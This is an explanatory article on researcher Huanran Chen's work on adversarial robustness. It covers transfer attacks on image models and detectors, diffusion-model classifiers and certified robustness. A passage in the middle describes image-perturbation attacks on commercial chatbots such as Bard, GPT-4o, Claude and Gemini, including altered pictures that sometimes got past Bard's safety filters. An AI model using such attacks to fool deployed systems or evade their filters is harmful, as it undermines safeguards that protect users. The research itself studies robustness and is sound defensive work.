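# Huanran Chen: career and research on adversarial robustness

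## Education, affiliations and research aims

Huanran Chen is a machine learning researcher and PhD student at Tsinghua University in Beijing, advised by Jun Zhu in the machine learning group TSAIL. Chen mainly studies adversarial examples, which are inputs changed slightly and deliberately to make a model give a wrong or unwanted output. The early papers develop such attacks on image models. Later ones turn diffusion models, which generate images by removing noise step by step, into classifiers that resist these attacks. The papers Chen has led since 2025 concern large language models. Chen did part of this work in 2026 at ByteDance Seed, the AI research division of the company behind TikTok.

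### Career

According to Chen's homepage, Chen began research in February 2022 as an intern under Xinxiao Wu at MCISLAB, a laboratory at Beijing Institute of Technology. In June 2022 Chen moved to VDIG, a group in Peking University's Wangxuan Institute, to work with Yongtao Wang. Chen's internship at TSAIL under Zhu began that November.

The affiliations on Chen's papers match these dates. *Bootstrap Generalization Ability from Loss Landscape Perspective* (Chen, Shao and colleagues, 2022) lists Chen and Wu at Beijing Institute of Technology. The team took third place with that work in a 2022 contest on recognising objects in unfamiliar surroundings. *T-SEA* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2022), which presented an attack on object detectors a few months later, lists Peking University as the affiliation. Huanran Chen shares first authorship of that paper with Hao Huang and Ziyan Chen.

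Chen's education before the doctorate is harder to establish. *Rethinking Model Ensemble in Transfer-based Adversarial Attacks* (Chen, Zhang et al., 2023) lists the School of Computer Science at Beijing Institute of Technology as Chen's first affiliation and Tsinghua as the second, with a note that Chen did the work at Tsinghua. *Robust Classification via a Single Diffusion Model* (Chen, Dong et al., 2024) lists the same two affiliations. This would fit a student enrolled at one university who did research at another. On the homepage, Chen adds only that he will soon lose access to an account at Beijing Institute of Technology, and gives no degree or year of graduation. A degree from the institute is therefore only a plausible inference.

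The evidence for when Chen's PhD began is also indirect. A June 2026 copy of the homepage still calls Chen an "incoming PhD student", but the text is older, probably from late 2024 or early 2025, because its reviewing list ends with ICLR and AISTATS 2025 and its list of papers ends with 2024. A profile drawn from Google Scholar puts the start in autumn 2025. A Tsinghua affiliation alone would not confirm this, since Chen already used one as an intern. But *Nexus*, by Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), lists a Tsinghua student account for Chen with the number 25, which agrees with the profile if the number marks the year of entry.

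Chen's papers also show links to two companies. The first version of *Understanding Pre-training and Fine-tuning from Loss Landscape Perspective*, by Chen, Dong and colleagues (2025), lists RealAI alongside Tsinghua, without giving a role or dates. Zhu and Yinpeng Dong, a close collaborator of Chen, had listed RealAI on earlier joint papers. The link to ByteDance Seed is more explicit. A note in *Nexus*, a paper on language model pretraining, places Chen's work there and names Xiao Li of ByteDance as project lead. The paper first appeared in April 2026, and a later text is dated 6 November 2026.

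### Adversarial examples, attacks and guarantees

Tsinghua University's *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses (for Deep Learning)* (2026) defines adversarial examples as real examples with added noise that people cannot perceive but that makes a model's output inaccurate. For example, an attacker might start with a photograph of a cat from CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small colour pictures in ten classes. Each picture has 32 by 32 pixels with three colour values per pixel, so a classifier processes it as a list of 3,072 numbers between 0 and 255. The attacker changes many of these numbers slightly, and the classifier labels the picture "dog" even though a person still sees the same cat.

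Without a limit on the changes the exercise would be empty, because an attacker could simply paste in a picture of a dog. Researchers therefore fix a size in advance. A common limit for CIFAR-10, which Chen and colleagues use for their diffusion classifier, is 8/255: no colour value may move by more than eight steps out of 255. If x is the original picture and x* the altered one, with all values rescaled to lie between 0 and 1, the condition reads

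‖x* − x‖∞ ≤ 8/255,

where the symbol on the left stands for the largest single change. The same paper also uses a limit of 0.5 on the ℓ2 norm, which is the square root of the sum of all squared changes. The two limits permit different attacks. Moving all 3,072 values by the full eight steps gives an ℓ2 norm of about 1.74, far over 0.5, while a strong change to one value can satisfy the ℓ2 limit and break the other. Adversarial robustness, the share of inputs on which a model stays correct under attack, is therefore meaningful only together with the limit that applied.

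Attacks also differ in what the attacker knows. In a white-box attack, the attacker has the whole model and can compute how to change each pixel to increase the error. A black-box attacker cannot see the model's internals. One option is to send the target many trial pictures and learn from its outputs, though Huang and colleagues point out that frequent queries may expose the attacker. The other is a transfer attack, in which the attacker alters a picture until it fools freely available models, called surrogates, and then tries it on the target. This often works because different models tend to share weaknesses, and Chen's early papers are about making it work more often.

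Much of Chen's work describes such questions in terms of the loss landscape. The loss measures a model's error as a number, which one can picture as the height of a surface. During training, the pictures stay fixed and the horizontal position represents the model's parameters. An attacker who alters the cat photograph keeps the model fixed and changes the pixel values, so the position represents those values instead. Both surfaces have far too many dimensions to draw, so researchers usually plot the loss at small steps along one direction.

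A low point on the loss surface is flat if the loss rises little a short distance away. Chen (2024) explains intuitively why flatness matters in *Loss Landscape and Generalization*, a set of conference slides. New data produce a surface slightly shifted from the one seen in training, and even a small shift raises the loss sharply at a narrow minimum but only a little at a flat one.

Testing a defence against known attacks shows only that those attacks fail, and a stronger one may appear later. Certified robustness is a mathematical guarantee that no change to the input within a stated size alters the output, whatever method the attacker uses. Randomized smoothing is a widely used way to obtain this guarantee. The defender makes many copies of the cat photograph, adds random noise to each, classifies them all and combines the answers. A small adversarial change to the photograph barely shifts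 the distribution of noisy copies, so the combined answer cannot change much. If "cat" leads by a wide enough margin, no change within the stated size can make another label win.

In their 2025 study of loss landscapes, Chen and colleagues explain why the averaging is necessary. Nobody can bound how steeply an ordinary neural network's output changes, but after averaging over Gaussian noise, the steepness depends on the noise's bell curve, which is known exactly. The guarantee also requires the model to recognise the cat under the noise, which gets harder as the noise increases.

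### Publications and co-authors

Counts of Chen's papers vary with the method of counting. *Huanran Chen*, a page on the bibliography site CSAuthors, has 35 entries for 2022 to 2026. The dblp team's *Huanran Chen* (2026), a bibliography last updated in March 2026, has 39 entries, made up of 13 published papers and 26 preprints (versions posted without waiting for peer review). Both lists count many works twice, as a preprint and as a published paper. Matching titles and authors reduces the 39 to about 26 distinct works, eight of which came out at conferences in 2024. Dong's publication list adds two papers accepted in 2025, at the conferences NeurIPS and ICCV, that the dblp list lacks. Chen asks people who want to discuss publication or citation numbers not to get in touch.

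Chen is the first-named author of six of the 26 works, which, with *Nexus*, form the main line of research. Yinpeng Dong is the most frequent of the collaborators considered here, having co-written 13 of the works. According to Dong's Tsinghua University staff profile, Dong completed a PhD under Zhu in 2022 and became an assistant professor at the College of AI in February 2025. The profile lists the diffusion classifiers among Dong's representative works. Dong also led the 2023 study of attacks on Google's chatbot Bard, with Chen as second author. Chen's homepage lists Dong, Hang Su and Zhu as advisers.

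Su and Xiao Yang, both at Tsinghua, worked with Chen on the transfer attacks and the diffusion classifiers. Yichi Zhang, also at Tsinghua, is second author of the ensemble attack paper and first author of MultiTrust, a benchmark for the trustworthiness of models that handle both images and text. Zeming Wei, whose homepage lists a PhD programme in mathematics at Peking University, worked with Chen on the robustness and loss landscape of language models. Chen began working with Shitong Shao earlier, on the 2022 paper on flat minima, when Shao was at Southeast University. Their later work together was mostly on making training more efficient, although Shao is also an author of the paper on certified diffusion classifiers.

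Several of these collaborations led to work outside the main line:

- Knowledge distillation trains a small "student" model to reproduce the outputs of a larger "teacher". Shao, Chen and others published a method for choosing the student's training data in 2023.
- Dataset condensation replaces a large training set with a much smaller synthetic one. Chen is an author of two papers on it, from 2024 and 2025.
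- Membership inference tries to determine whether a particular item was in a model's training data. A 2024 paper exploits the finding that text-to-image diffusion models overfit more to pairs of image and caption than to images alone.
- Sharpness-aware minimization trains a model to withstand the worst small change to its parameters, and adversarial training does the same for changes to its inputs. A 2024 paper with Wei sets out a theoretical connection between the two.

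Chen has also written software that other researchers can reuse, and reports reproducing more than ten types of diffusion model, more than ten attacks and more than ten defences.

### Research aims

On the homepage, Chen states a general ambition to "elevate AI to the realm of science" and move it beyond an approach centred on engineering. Chen means that researchers should observe a phenomenon, propose several explanations, build theories from them, test the theories' predictions and only then design a method.

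The 2024 slides present the 2022 paper on flat minima as an example of this. The work began with the observation that models trained more slowly did better on new data. Chen conjectured that flatness was responsible. The argument about shifted surfaces supported this theoretically, and measurements of the curvature of different minima tested it. The work led to new methods, including a rule that keeps the learning rate (the size of each training step) high and lowers it only when the loss has almost stopped changing. Chen and colleagues credit this rule with a 1.5% improvement.

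The paper is less tidy than the slides suggest. It takes the link between flatness and generalization from earlier research and applies it to a competition, and one of its comparisons complicates the theory. Ordinary training reached 83% accuracy. A technique meant to find flatter minima reached only 82% when used from the start, but 84.6% when used after ordinary training. The paper attributes this to the technique settling in a flat but poor region when used alone. On this evidence, flatness helps a model that has already found a good solution but is not enough on its own.

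Chen writes that most of the field treats a problem as a mapping from inputs to outputs, trains a neural network on it directly and expects larger models to do better. In Chen's view, some faults of this approach may persist at any scale, and academic researchers should find out which. Chen gives adversarial examples as one candidate, and also doubts whether large models learn probability distributions or reasoning. Chen argues that researchers should meanwhile explore other ways of storing information, optimising and mapping inputs to outputs, so that the field has alternatives if the present approach stops improving. This argument requires only a real chance that scaling will fail and a judgement that industry will not fund the alternatives.

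The doubt about reasoning is now much less convincing, because Chen wrote before AI systems began to prove major results. In October 2026 an OpenAI system produced a machine-checked refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, the long-standing assumption that the logic problem 3-SAT requires exponential time (Lance Fortnow, "The Exponential Time Refutation", October 2026). The doubt about adversarial examples is separate, because a model that can prove a theorem may still give a harmful answer when an attacker rewords the prompt. Both doubts concern how models learn and fail. The homepage and the slides don't discuss AI governance or catastrophic risk.

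Chen's homepage lists the diffusion classifiers under "Creating Fundamentally Different Learning Paradigms". The heading fits the ambition better than the results so far, because a diffusion classifier is still a neural network trained on a large dataset by gradient descent. It differs in being trained to remove noise from images rather than to output labels. *Nexus* is closer still to the usual approach, since it tries to improve the pretraining of language models without replacing it. The attacks on image models are listed with the 2022 paper under "Optimization and Generalization", because Chen treats fooling an unseen model as the same kind of problem as performing well on unseen data.

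## Attacks that transfer between models, 2022 to 2024

### From flat minima to altered images

Chen's 2022 paper on flat minima was about ordinary training, with no attacker. According to Chen's summary, it proposed a network design, a learning rate schedule and a training procedure, all meant to lead training towards flatter minima. It also explained older training tricks as ways of flattening the loss.

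The paper's reasoning about flat minima and new data also applies to transfer attacks. Someone training a classifier adjusts its parameters to lower the loss on training pictures, hoping that the loss will also be low on new ones. An attacker adjusts pixels instead, with the surrogate models in place of the training pictures and the unseen target model in place of the new ones. A picture that fools only the surrogates has overfitted to them. Chen and colleagues credit this comparison to a 2018 paper led by Yinpeng Dong.

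Huang and colleagues used the comparison to attack object detectors, models that locate and name objects in pictures. Their attack, T-SEA, places a patterned patch over each person so that the detector misses them. In learning theory, the gap between performance on training data and on new data is at most of order √(log c / N), where N is the amount of training data and c measures the complexity of what is being trained. When a patch is being trained, the detectors count as training data along with the pictures. Suitable detectors are hard to collect, so the team simulated many detectors with one by randomly changing how strongly its internal layers contribute to the output. They also varied the pictures and masked random parts of the patch to reduce its complexity.

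T-SEA measured success by the detectors' mean average precision, which scores how well they find the right objects in the right places. Each detector's own output on clean pictures counted as 100, so a lower score meant a stronger attack. A T-SEA patch made on one detector, YOLOv2, cut the average score of seven others to 9.16, compared with 36.46 for AdvPatch, the earlier attack that T-SEA builds on. A plain grey patch left scores between 62 and 82.

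Nearly three quarters of that improvement came from using a smaller patch during training and a steadier rule for lowering the learning rate, which closely resembles the one in the 2022 paper. These two changes, both simpler than the random variation, brought the average down to 16.59 on their own. The choice of surrogate also mattered a great deal. When the team made the patch on a small version of YOLOv3 instead, the other detectors still averaged 47.93.

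### The common weakness attack

Attackers with several surrogates had usually averaged the models' outputs or losses and optimised the result. In their 2023 paper on ensembles, published at ICLR in 2024, Chen and colleagues asked what else about the surrogates predicts success on an unseen model. To answer this, they approximated the loss on such a model. The loss measures how far the attack is from succeeding, so the attacker wants it to be low.

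Let x be the altered picture, written as a list of pixel values, and let pᵢ be the nearest picture at which the loss Lᵢ of model i has a minimum. Close to that minimum,

Lᵢ(x) ≈ Lᵢ(pᵢ) + ½ (x − pᵢ)ᵀ Hᵢ (x − pᵢ).

Hᵢ is the Hessian, a table of second derivatives that describes how sharply the loss curves in each direction. The expression has no first-order term because the slope at a minimum is zero. The attacker wants the average of this expression over all the models that might be the target.

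The first term is the loss at the bottom of each model's own valley. Earlier theoretical work had shown that local minima of neural networks are nearly as low as the global one, so the team saw little to gain there. The second term is the price of x not being at the bottom for every model at once. Its average obeys

E[(x − pᵢ)ᵀ Hᵢ (x − pᵢ)] ≤ E[‖Hᵢ‖F] · E[‖x − pᵢ‖²].

The first factor on the right measures the overall size of the Hessian, and is small when the loss is flat. The second is the average squared distance from x to the models' minima, and is small when those minima lie close to x and therefore to one another. Chen and colleagues call a point where both factors are small a "common weakness" of the models. Splitting the average into a product is valid only if sharpness and distance are unrelated across models, which the paper assumes on intuitive grounds.

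Two surrogates and a picture with a single pixel are enough to see why closeness matters. Suppose the losses are

L₁(x) = h(x − d)² and L₂(x) = h(x + d)².

The two loss curves have their minima at d and −d, and h sets how steeply both rise. The average loss is lowest at x = 0, halfway between the minima, where it equals hd². If h and d are both 1, this lowest average loss is 1. Moving the minima to ½ and −½ reduces it to ¼, while halving h reduces it only to ½.

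The attacker can't move the minima in this example, but a real classifier's loss has many minima spread over thousands of pixel values, so the attacker can look for a region where the minima of different models lie close together. Minimising the average loss on the surrogates already favours such regions to some extent, but closeness deserves separate attention because the target is unseen. If the surrogates' minima are widely scattered, the target's minimum is probably far away as well. The paper proves a version of this for the simple case in which the minima follow a Gaussian distribution around a common centre. Chen later returned to the closeness of minima in work on pretraining language models.

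The attacker doesn't know where each model's minimum is, but can compute each model's gradient gᵢ, the slope of its loss at x. Near a minimum, the gradient grows with the distance from it. At the best point for the surrogates as a group, their gradients add up to zero. In the example, the slopes at x = 0 are −2hd and 2hd, so the two models pull equally hard in opposite directions. Gradients that add up to zero can stop opposing one another only if they all shrink, and a small gradient means that x is near that model's minimum. This is why encouraging the gradients to agree brings the minima together. For n surrogates the paper derives

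(1/n) Σ ‖x − pᵢ‖² ≤ −(2M/n) Σ gᵢ·gⱼ,

where the sum on the right runs over all pairs of models and M is the largest value of ‖Hᵢ⁻¹‖F². In the example both sides equal d², so the bound is exact. In general it is looser, because M grows as the loss gets flatter. The formula motivates the method but does not guarantee that it works.

The common weakness attack (CWA) uses separate procedures for flatness and closeness. It promotes flatness by applying sharpness-aware minimization to the pixels. Each round first moves the picture slightly in the direction that hurts the attack most, then calculates the improvement from there. This favours regions where small shifts make little difference. CWA promotes closeness by taking a small step for each surrogate in turn, starting where the last step ended, instead of averaging the surrogates. A Taylor expansion shows that the combined movement includes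 a push towards gradients that point the same way. CWA can be added to most existing attacks.

### How well the attack transferred

The main test used 1,000 pictures from a 2017 competition and let the attacks change each pixel by up to 16/255, twice the usual limit for CIFAR-10. Four of the six surrogates were ordinary ResNets, a standard family of image classifiers, and two were adversarially trained. The 31 targets were 16 ordinary classifiers, eight adversarially trained ones and seven other defences. The team compared CWA with ten earlier attacks.

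When added to SSA, an attack that varies the picture's frequency content, CWA fooled most ordinary classifiers more than 99% of the time. It also succeeded in 97.5% of attempts against DiffPure, a defence that cleans each picture with a diffusion model before classifying it. A standard momentum attack, which smooths the direction of successive steps, succeeded in 76.0% of attempts against DiffPure.

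The differences were largest on adversarially trained targets. CWA without momentum fooled an adversarially trained ResNet-50 in 72.9% of cases, compared with 30.9% for a basic iterative attack using the same surrogates. However, one of those surrogates was also an adversarially trained ResNet-50.

CWA's large gains on adversarially trained models came from having similar models among the surrogates. In a further experiment with only the four ordinary ResNets as surrogates, CWA with momentum fooled the same target 35.7% of the time, compared with 34.1% for momentum alone. Adding CWA to SSA lowered the success rate on seven of the eight adversarially trained models. Chen and colleagues present this experiment as evidence that CWA still works with less varied surrogates, and it does against most ordinary classifiers. CWA exploits what the surrogates have in common with the target, and ordinary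 ResNets seem to have little in common with adversarially trained networks.

The paper also reports on whether CWA changes the loss landscape as intended. Plots of the loss around the altered pictures show flatter curves and closer minima than the momentum attack produces. These plots support the theory better than the gradient measurements do. The average cosine similarity between a surrogate's gradient and a target's rose only from 0.024 to 0.032, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means perpendicular, so the gradients remained almost unrelated.

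CWA also worked on object detectors. The team made a patch using two detectors and measured the average score across eight, including those two. CWA lowered the score to 9.85, compared with 31.48 for averaging the two detectors' losses, as in the T-SEA baseline.

### Bard and other chatbots

The same paper contains a first test on a commercial chatbot, Google's Bard, which had recently begun to accept images. A chatbot describes a picture in words, so there is no single label to change. The team therefore attacked image encoders, the components that turn a picture into a list of numbers for the rest of the model to use. Their surrogates were the encoders of a vision transformer, CLIP (which matches pictures with captions) and BLIP-2 (which describes pictures). They altered each picture to move its numbers as far as possible from the original's.

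Chen and coauthors tested Bard on 100 images and sorted its failures into misdescription, "blindness" and refusal. With a perturbation limit of 16/255, SSA with CWA caused misdescription in 12% of cases, blindness in 27% and refusal in 4%. At 32/255, the misdescription rate was 28%, compared with 20% for SSA alone.

Dong and Chen followed this up with seven co-authors in *How Robust is Google's Bard to Adversarial Image Attacks?*, posted in September 2023 and presented at a NeurIPS workshop. The study compared attacks on image encoders with attacks on complete models that take in images and produce text. An attack succeeded if Bard described the picture wrongly. In the study's code repository, *Attack Bard*, Dong, Chen and colleagues (2023) report success rates of 22% for the attack on encoders and 10% for the attack on text descriptions, compared with 0% without an attack. Bard also refused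 to answer 5% of the time under the encoder attack, compared with 1% for unaltered pictures.

According to the repository, the attacks succeeded more often against other chatbots than against Bard, with rates of 26% for Microsoft's Bing Chat, 45% for OpenAI's GPT-4 and 86% for Baidu's ERNIE Bot. The study also found that altered pictures could sometimes get past Bard's safety filters.

*Adversarial Robustness of Vision in Open Foundation Models* (2025) still cites the 22% figure as evidence that closed commercial models are vulnerable through their image input. The figure comes from the 2023 version of Bard, which is long out of date, so it cannot be applied to current chatbots.

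According to Chen's homepage, this study broke "VLMs like GPT-4, Claude, Gemini" more than 50% of the time. (A VLM, or vision-language model, handles both images and text.) The published rates do not support this, since the rate for GPT-4 was 45% and neither Claude nor Gemini is among the chatbots listed. The claim is most likely based on a later paper.

### Scaling the number of surrogates

In *Scaling Laws for Black-box Adversarial Attacks* (2024), joint first authors Chuan Liu and Huanran Chen and their colleagues measured the effect of adding surrogate models to an attack. Earlier attacks had typically used only a few, which the CWA paper treated as a practical limit to work around. The new study used up to 64.

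It also set a harder task. Instead of accepting any error, the attacker had to make the target see a particular object: a cat, car, ship, deer or bird. The team used 100 pictures, a limit of 8/255 and seven image classifiers as targets. With T surrogates, the success rate closely followed

success rate = α log T + C,

where α and C are constants fitted to the data. Each doubling of T therefore adds the same number of percentage points, so going from 32 surrogates to 64 gains about as much as going from one to two. The line can't continue indefinitely, since no rate exceeds 100%, and the authors had to use a much tighter limit of 2/255 to see it at all when any error counted as a success.

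The paper includes a theorem about large ensembles. If the surrogates are independent random draws from the population of possible targets, the altered picture approaches the best possible one at a rate of 1/√T, and its average loss approaches the minimum at a rate of 1/T. Public classifiers are not independent draws, because many share training data and designs. Liu and colleagues acknowledge this, so they treat the theorem only as a sign that the process converges and base the logarithmic law on the measurements.

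Adding surrogates helped much less when the attack simply averaged their gradients. The gradients of many ordinary models point in nearly random directions, so their average shrinks towards zero and the attack stalls. CWA avoids this by encouraging agreement between the gradients, and an older method avoids it by reducing their variance.

Compared with small ensembles, the same 64 ordinary classifiers also raised the attack success rate by more than 20 percentage points on adversarially trained models and by more than 30 against the DiffPure defence. The CWA experiments with only ordinary ResNets had gained almost nothing on adversarially trained models. A large, varied set of ordinary surrogates apparently works better against such models than four similar ones.

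To attack commercial chatbots, the team switched to 12 image encoders, mostly versions of CLIP. They asked each chatbot to describe the altered picture and had GPT-4 judge whether the description mentioned the intended object. The table gives the lowest and highest success rates across the five objects.

| Chatbot | Limit of 8/255 | Limit of 16/255 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 22–58% | 52–99% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 23–68% | 55–99% |
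| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 18–56% | 42–91% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 16–40% | 50–92% |

The homepage's "50%+" probably refers to these results. At the looser limit, the average success rate is well above 50% on all four chatbots, although it falls below 50% on Claude when the object is a car. The paper's headline success rate of above 90% on GPT-4o holds at 16/255 for cats, ships and birds, but the rate for cars was 52%.

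The success rates also depend on how success was judged. A description counted as a success if it mentioned the object at all, even if the chatbot also remarked that the picture looked noisy or edited. The paper's stricter measure excluded such cases and gave rates about ten percentage points lower at 8/255. All of these models date from 2024 or earlier, so the rates are weak evidence about later models.

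### MultiTrust

*MultiTrust* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2024), which Chen wrote with 12 others, tested 21 models that handle images and text, four of them proprietary, on 32 tasks covering truthfulness, safety, robustness, fairness and privacy. Two of the tasks used transfer attacks on pictures of simple objects. Attacks meant to cause any wrong description reduced the accuracy of most models from over 90% to below 20%. When the attack was meant to make a model name a particular object, more than half of the models did so over 50% of the time.

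Two open models, CogVLM and InternVL-Chat, were much more robust. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to their larger, unusual image encoders, which share less with the surrogates. They warn that the advantage can disappear if an attacker adds those encoders to the surrogates, which is consistent with the CWA results on adversarially trained models. *Unveiling Trust in Multimodal Large Language Models* (2025) expands the benchmark into MultiTrust-X, which keeps the same five categories and still includes resistance to adversarial inputs under robustness.

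## Diffusion models as robust classifiers, 2023 to 2024

### Gaps in the existing defences

Chen began working on defences while also working on transfer attacks. Adversarial training was the strongest defence at the time, but it mainly protects a model against the kind of attack used in training. Chen and colleagues found that a CIFAR-10 classifier trained against ℓ∞ attacks had 70.90% robust accuracy under those attacks but only 2.93% under StAdv, which shifts pixels slightly instead of recolouring them.

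The main alternative was DiffPure, which adds noise to an image and cleans it with a diffusion model before classifying it. Its developers had reported 71.29% robust accuracy. An attacker who knows about the cleaning step can target the whole system, but calculating gradients through it takes a lot of memory, and the original test relied on a shortcut. Chen and colleagues calculated the exact gradients, averaged them over the random noise and took larger steps, which reduced DiffPure's robust accuracy to 44.53%.

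The cleaned images still showed the right object, but they retained traces of the attack that misled the classifier. This suggested removing the classifier and using the diffusion model itself to identify the object.

### The Robust Diffusion Classifier

*Robust Classification via a Single Diffusion Model*, published at ICML in 2024, turns this idea into the Robust Diffusion Classifier (RDC). Two other groups built similar classifiers in 2023 to recognise objects without task-specific training, but they did not study attacks.

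An ordinary classifier learns p(y|x), the probability of label y given picture x. A diffusion model that generates pictures from labels captures the reverse, p(x|y), which is how likely the picture is among pictures with that label. Bayes' rule gets from one to the other:

p(y|x) = p(x|y) p(y) / Σₖ p(x|k) p(k),

where the sum runs over all labels k. If all labels are equally common, p(y) cancels out.

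Nobody can compute p(x|y) directly for a diffusion model, because the model could have produced the same picture through countless sequences of denoising steps. The team therefore uses a stand-in. They add random noise to the picture, give the model label y and let it predict the noise. The average squared error of these predictions, over many noise levels, is the denoising error E(y). Apart from a small constant, −E(y) is a lower bound on log p(x|y), so the classifier becomes

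p(y|x) = exp(−E(y)) / Σₖ exp(−E(k)).

Suppose a cat photograph has denoising errors of 2 under "cat", 3 under "dog" and 5 under "ship". The exponentials of the negated errors are 0.135, 0.050 and 0.007, which give "cat" a probability of 71% and "dog" 26%. To change the answer, an attacker has to alter the photograph until the model denoises it better as a dog than as a cat. Errors of 2.6 for "cat" and 2.4 for "dog", with "ship" unchanged, would give "dog" 53%.

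Chen and colleagues argue that this is hard to do when the diffusion model is good. They derived the formula for a perfect model, which in effect compares the picture with real examples of each label, and found that it had 100% robust accuracy. However, they defined "perfect" as having the lowest possible error on both the training and test pictures, so the model could compare every attacked picture with its original. The result shows what an ideal model could do, but it is little evidence of how a trained one would perform. The actual diffusion classifier had only 35.94% robust accuracy under the ℓ∞ limit, and its denoising errors on attacked pictures were much larger than the ideal model's.

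RDC addresses this by adjusting the picture before classifying it. Because the correct label is not yet known, it lowers the denoising error that the model makes without any label, which moves the picture towards a more likely one nearby. The adjustment takes five steps and changes each pixel value by at most 8/255. A smaller limit leaves the picture in the region where the attack works, while a larger one can turn it into a picture of something else.

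The remaining problem was speed, since the classifier must repeat the denoising for every label. The team changed the last layer of the network so that it predicts the noise for all ten labels at once, which cut the time per picture from 9.86 to 1.43 seconds. When trained from scratch in the usual way, this network was only 60% accurate, so they trained it to copy the predictions of an ordinary diffusion model. They had also trained a version directly to separate the labels. It reached 82.48% accuracy on unaltered test pictures but 0% under attack, which suggests that the robustness comes from learning to denoise. Chen and colleagues say they do not fully understand why.

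### How well RDC withstood attacks

The main test used 512 random images from the CIFAR-10 test set, because running the attacks on all 10,000 would have taken too much computation. The ℓ∞ and ℓ2 attacks came from AutoAttack, a standard collection of strong attacks, with perturbation limits of 8/255 and 0.5 respectively. The table shows the percentage of images that each defence classified correctly.

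| Defence | No attack | ℓ∞ | ℓ2 | StAdv |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training against ℓ∞ | 93.36 | 70.90 | 69.73 | 2.93 |
| Adversarial training against ℓ2 | 95.90 | 53.32 | 84.77 | 5.08 |
| DiffPure | 90.97 | 44.53 | 72.65 | 12.89 |
| Diffusion classifier alone | 93.55 | 35.94 | 76.95 | 93.55 |
| RDC | 89.85 | 75.67 | 82.03 | 89.45 |

RDC's 75.67% is 4.77 percentage points above the best adversarially trained model, a difference of about 24 images. The slower version, which handles each label separately, reached 80.07%. RDC's more distinctive advantage is that a single model holds up under all three attacks without having trained on any of them. The StAdv result is less impressive than it looks, because StAdv did not lower the accuracy of the plain diffusion classifier at all and may be a poor attack on this type of model.

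The tests on other datasets used even fewer images. On 128 images from CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, RDC scored 53.12%, compared with 42.67% for the best adversarially trained model. On 256 images from a simplified version of ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, it led by less than two points, a difference of about four images.

The ℓ∞ figure also depends on whether the attack was strong enough. An exact attack on RDC has to differentiate through the adjustment, which also uses gradients, and there was enough memory for this only when the adjustment took a single step. With one step, robust accuracy was 69.53% under the exact attack and 69.92% under an approximate attack that ignores how the adjustment responds to changes in the picture. Chen and colleagues concluded that the approximation was good enough and used it for the full five steps, where they could not compare it with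 the exact attack.

Other evidence also indicated that the attack worked properly. RDC's gradients vary little from one run to the next, so randomness was not hiding a weakness. The same kind of attack had reduced accuracy to 0% for the version trained to separate labels. An attack designed to get past the adjustment step was less effective than the standard one.

### ADBM and the rival approach

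Chen is also third author of *ADBM* (Li, Sun and colleagues, 2024), an attempt to improve the image-cleaning method DiffPure while keeping its separate classifier. The paper appeared at ICLR in 2025.

DiffPure adds noise to a picture to remove an attack, but too little noise leaves the attack in place and too much destroys the picture. ADBM (adversarial diffusion bridge model) reduces this problem by training the diffusion model further on attacked pictures, so that it learns to turn a noisy attacked picture back into the clean original. The extra training takes about a tenth as many steps as the original training.

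Li and colleagues first re-tested DiffPure, using 200 attack steps and averaging 20 gradients per step. They measured 45.83%, close to the earlier result from Chen's team. In their main comparison, which used a faster version of DiffPure, ADBM scored 47.7% under the ℓ∞ limit and DiffPure 42.2%. The best adversarially trained model scored 70.72%, but fell to 8.48% under ℓ1 attacks, which limit the sum of all changes. ADBM scored 49.6% under the same attacks.

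The comparison leaves out RDC, which Li and colleagues describe as needing thousands of times as much computation as DiffPure. The timings in the RDC paper do not support this, at 1.43 seconds per image for RDC and 0.60 to 0.72 for DiffPure. ADBM's tests used five cleaning steps for DiffPure instead of about 100, but even that would make RDC only a few dozen times slower.

### From tests to guarantees

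DiffPure had lost more than 25 points once researchers attacked it properly, and the same could happen to RDC. Chen, Dong and colleagues therefore looked for certified robustness, and presented the work at NeurIPS in 2024 as *Diffusion Models are Certifiably Robust Classifiers*. The paper covers diffusion classifiers without RDC's adjustment step.

They first bounded how fast the classifier's output can change. If an attacker moves the picture by a distance d, measured in the ℓ2 norm, the probability of any label changes by at most L·d. The number L, called a Lipschitz constant, is

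L = (1/(2√2)) · (√(2/π) + 2/√D) · (1/T) Σ wₜ/σₜ.

Here D is the number of pixel values, T is the number of noise levels, σₜ is the amount of noise at level t, and wₜ is the weight of that level in the denoising error. This bound is possible because the denoising error is already an average over Gaussian noise. The term with D is almost zero for large images, so L does not grow with image size.

Suppose the most likely label has probability p_A and the runner-up p_B. An attack can lower one while raising the other, so the answer is safe against any change smaller than

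R = (p_A − p_B) / (2L).

This radius cannot exceed 0.39, because two probabilities differ by at most 1. The average over test pictures was 0.156, well below the limit of 0.5 in the RDC tests. The guarantee is weak because it assumes the output changes at the maximum possible rate all the way from the original picture to the altered one.

Randomized smoothing gives a better guarantee by taking account of how confident the classifier is on each picture. If σ is the amount of noise, and p_A and p_B are now the two labels' shares of the vote among the noisy copies, the certified radius is

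R = (σ/2) · (Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B)),

where Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into the matching point on the standard bell curve. If the defender knows only that the winning label has a share p, the runner-up can have at most 1 − p, and the formula becomes R = σΦ⁻¹(p).

With σ = 0.5 and p = 0.9, Φ⁻¹(p) is about 1.28 and the radius is about 0.64, so no change to the cat photograph with an ℓ2 norm below 0.64 can alter the answer. A change of nearly that size, spread evenly over all 3,072 values, would move each by almost three steps out of 255. With p = 0.99 the radius would be 1.16, so this method has no fixed ceiling like 0.39. In practice the defender uses a cautiously low estimate of p from a finite number of copies, so the guarantee holds with high statistical confidence, and more copies allow a larger radius.

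The original diffusion classifier was designed for clean pictures, so Chen and colleagues derived new lower bounds on the likelihood of noisy ones and called the resulting models noised diffusion classifiers. At each noise level above that of the input picture, the exact version compares where a denoising step should lead, given that picture, with where the model's step leads under a particular label.

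An approximate version works better. It denoises the picture once, without a label, and treats the result as the original. It then adds more noise to the picture and checks which label best helps the model recover that result. The paper shows that this amounts to averaging many exact classifiers for the price of one extra run of the network. At radius 0.75, it raised certified accuracy from 35.7% to 50.8%. (Certified accuracy is the share of pictures that the classifier labels correctly with a guarantee of at least the stated radius.)

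The next table compares the approximate version with the original randomized smoothing and with DensePure, an earlier method that cleans each noisy copy with a diffusion model and then uses a separate classifier. It shows certified accuracy in per cent on 512 images from each dataset.

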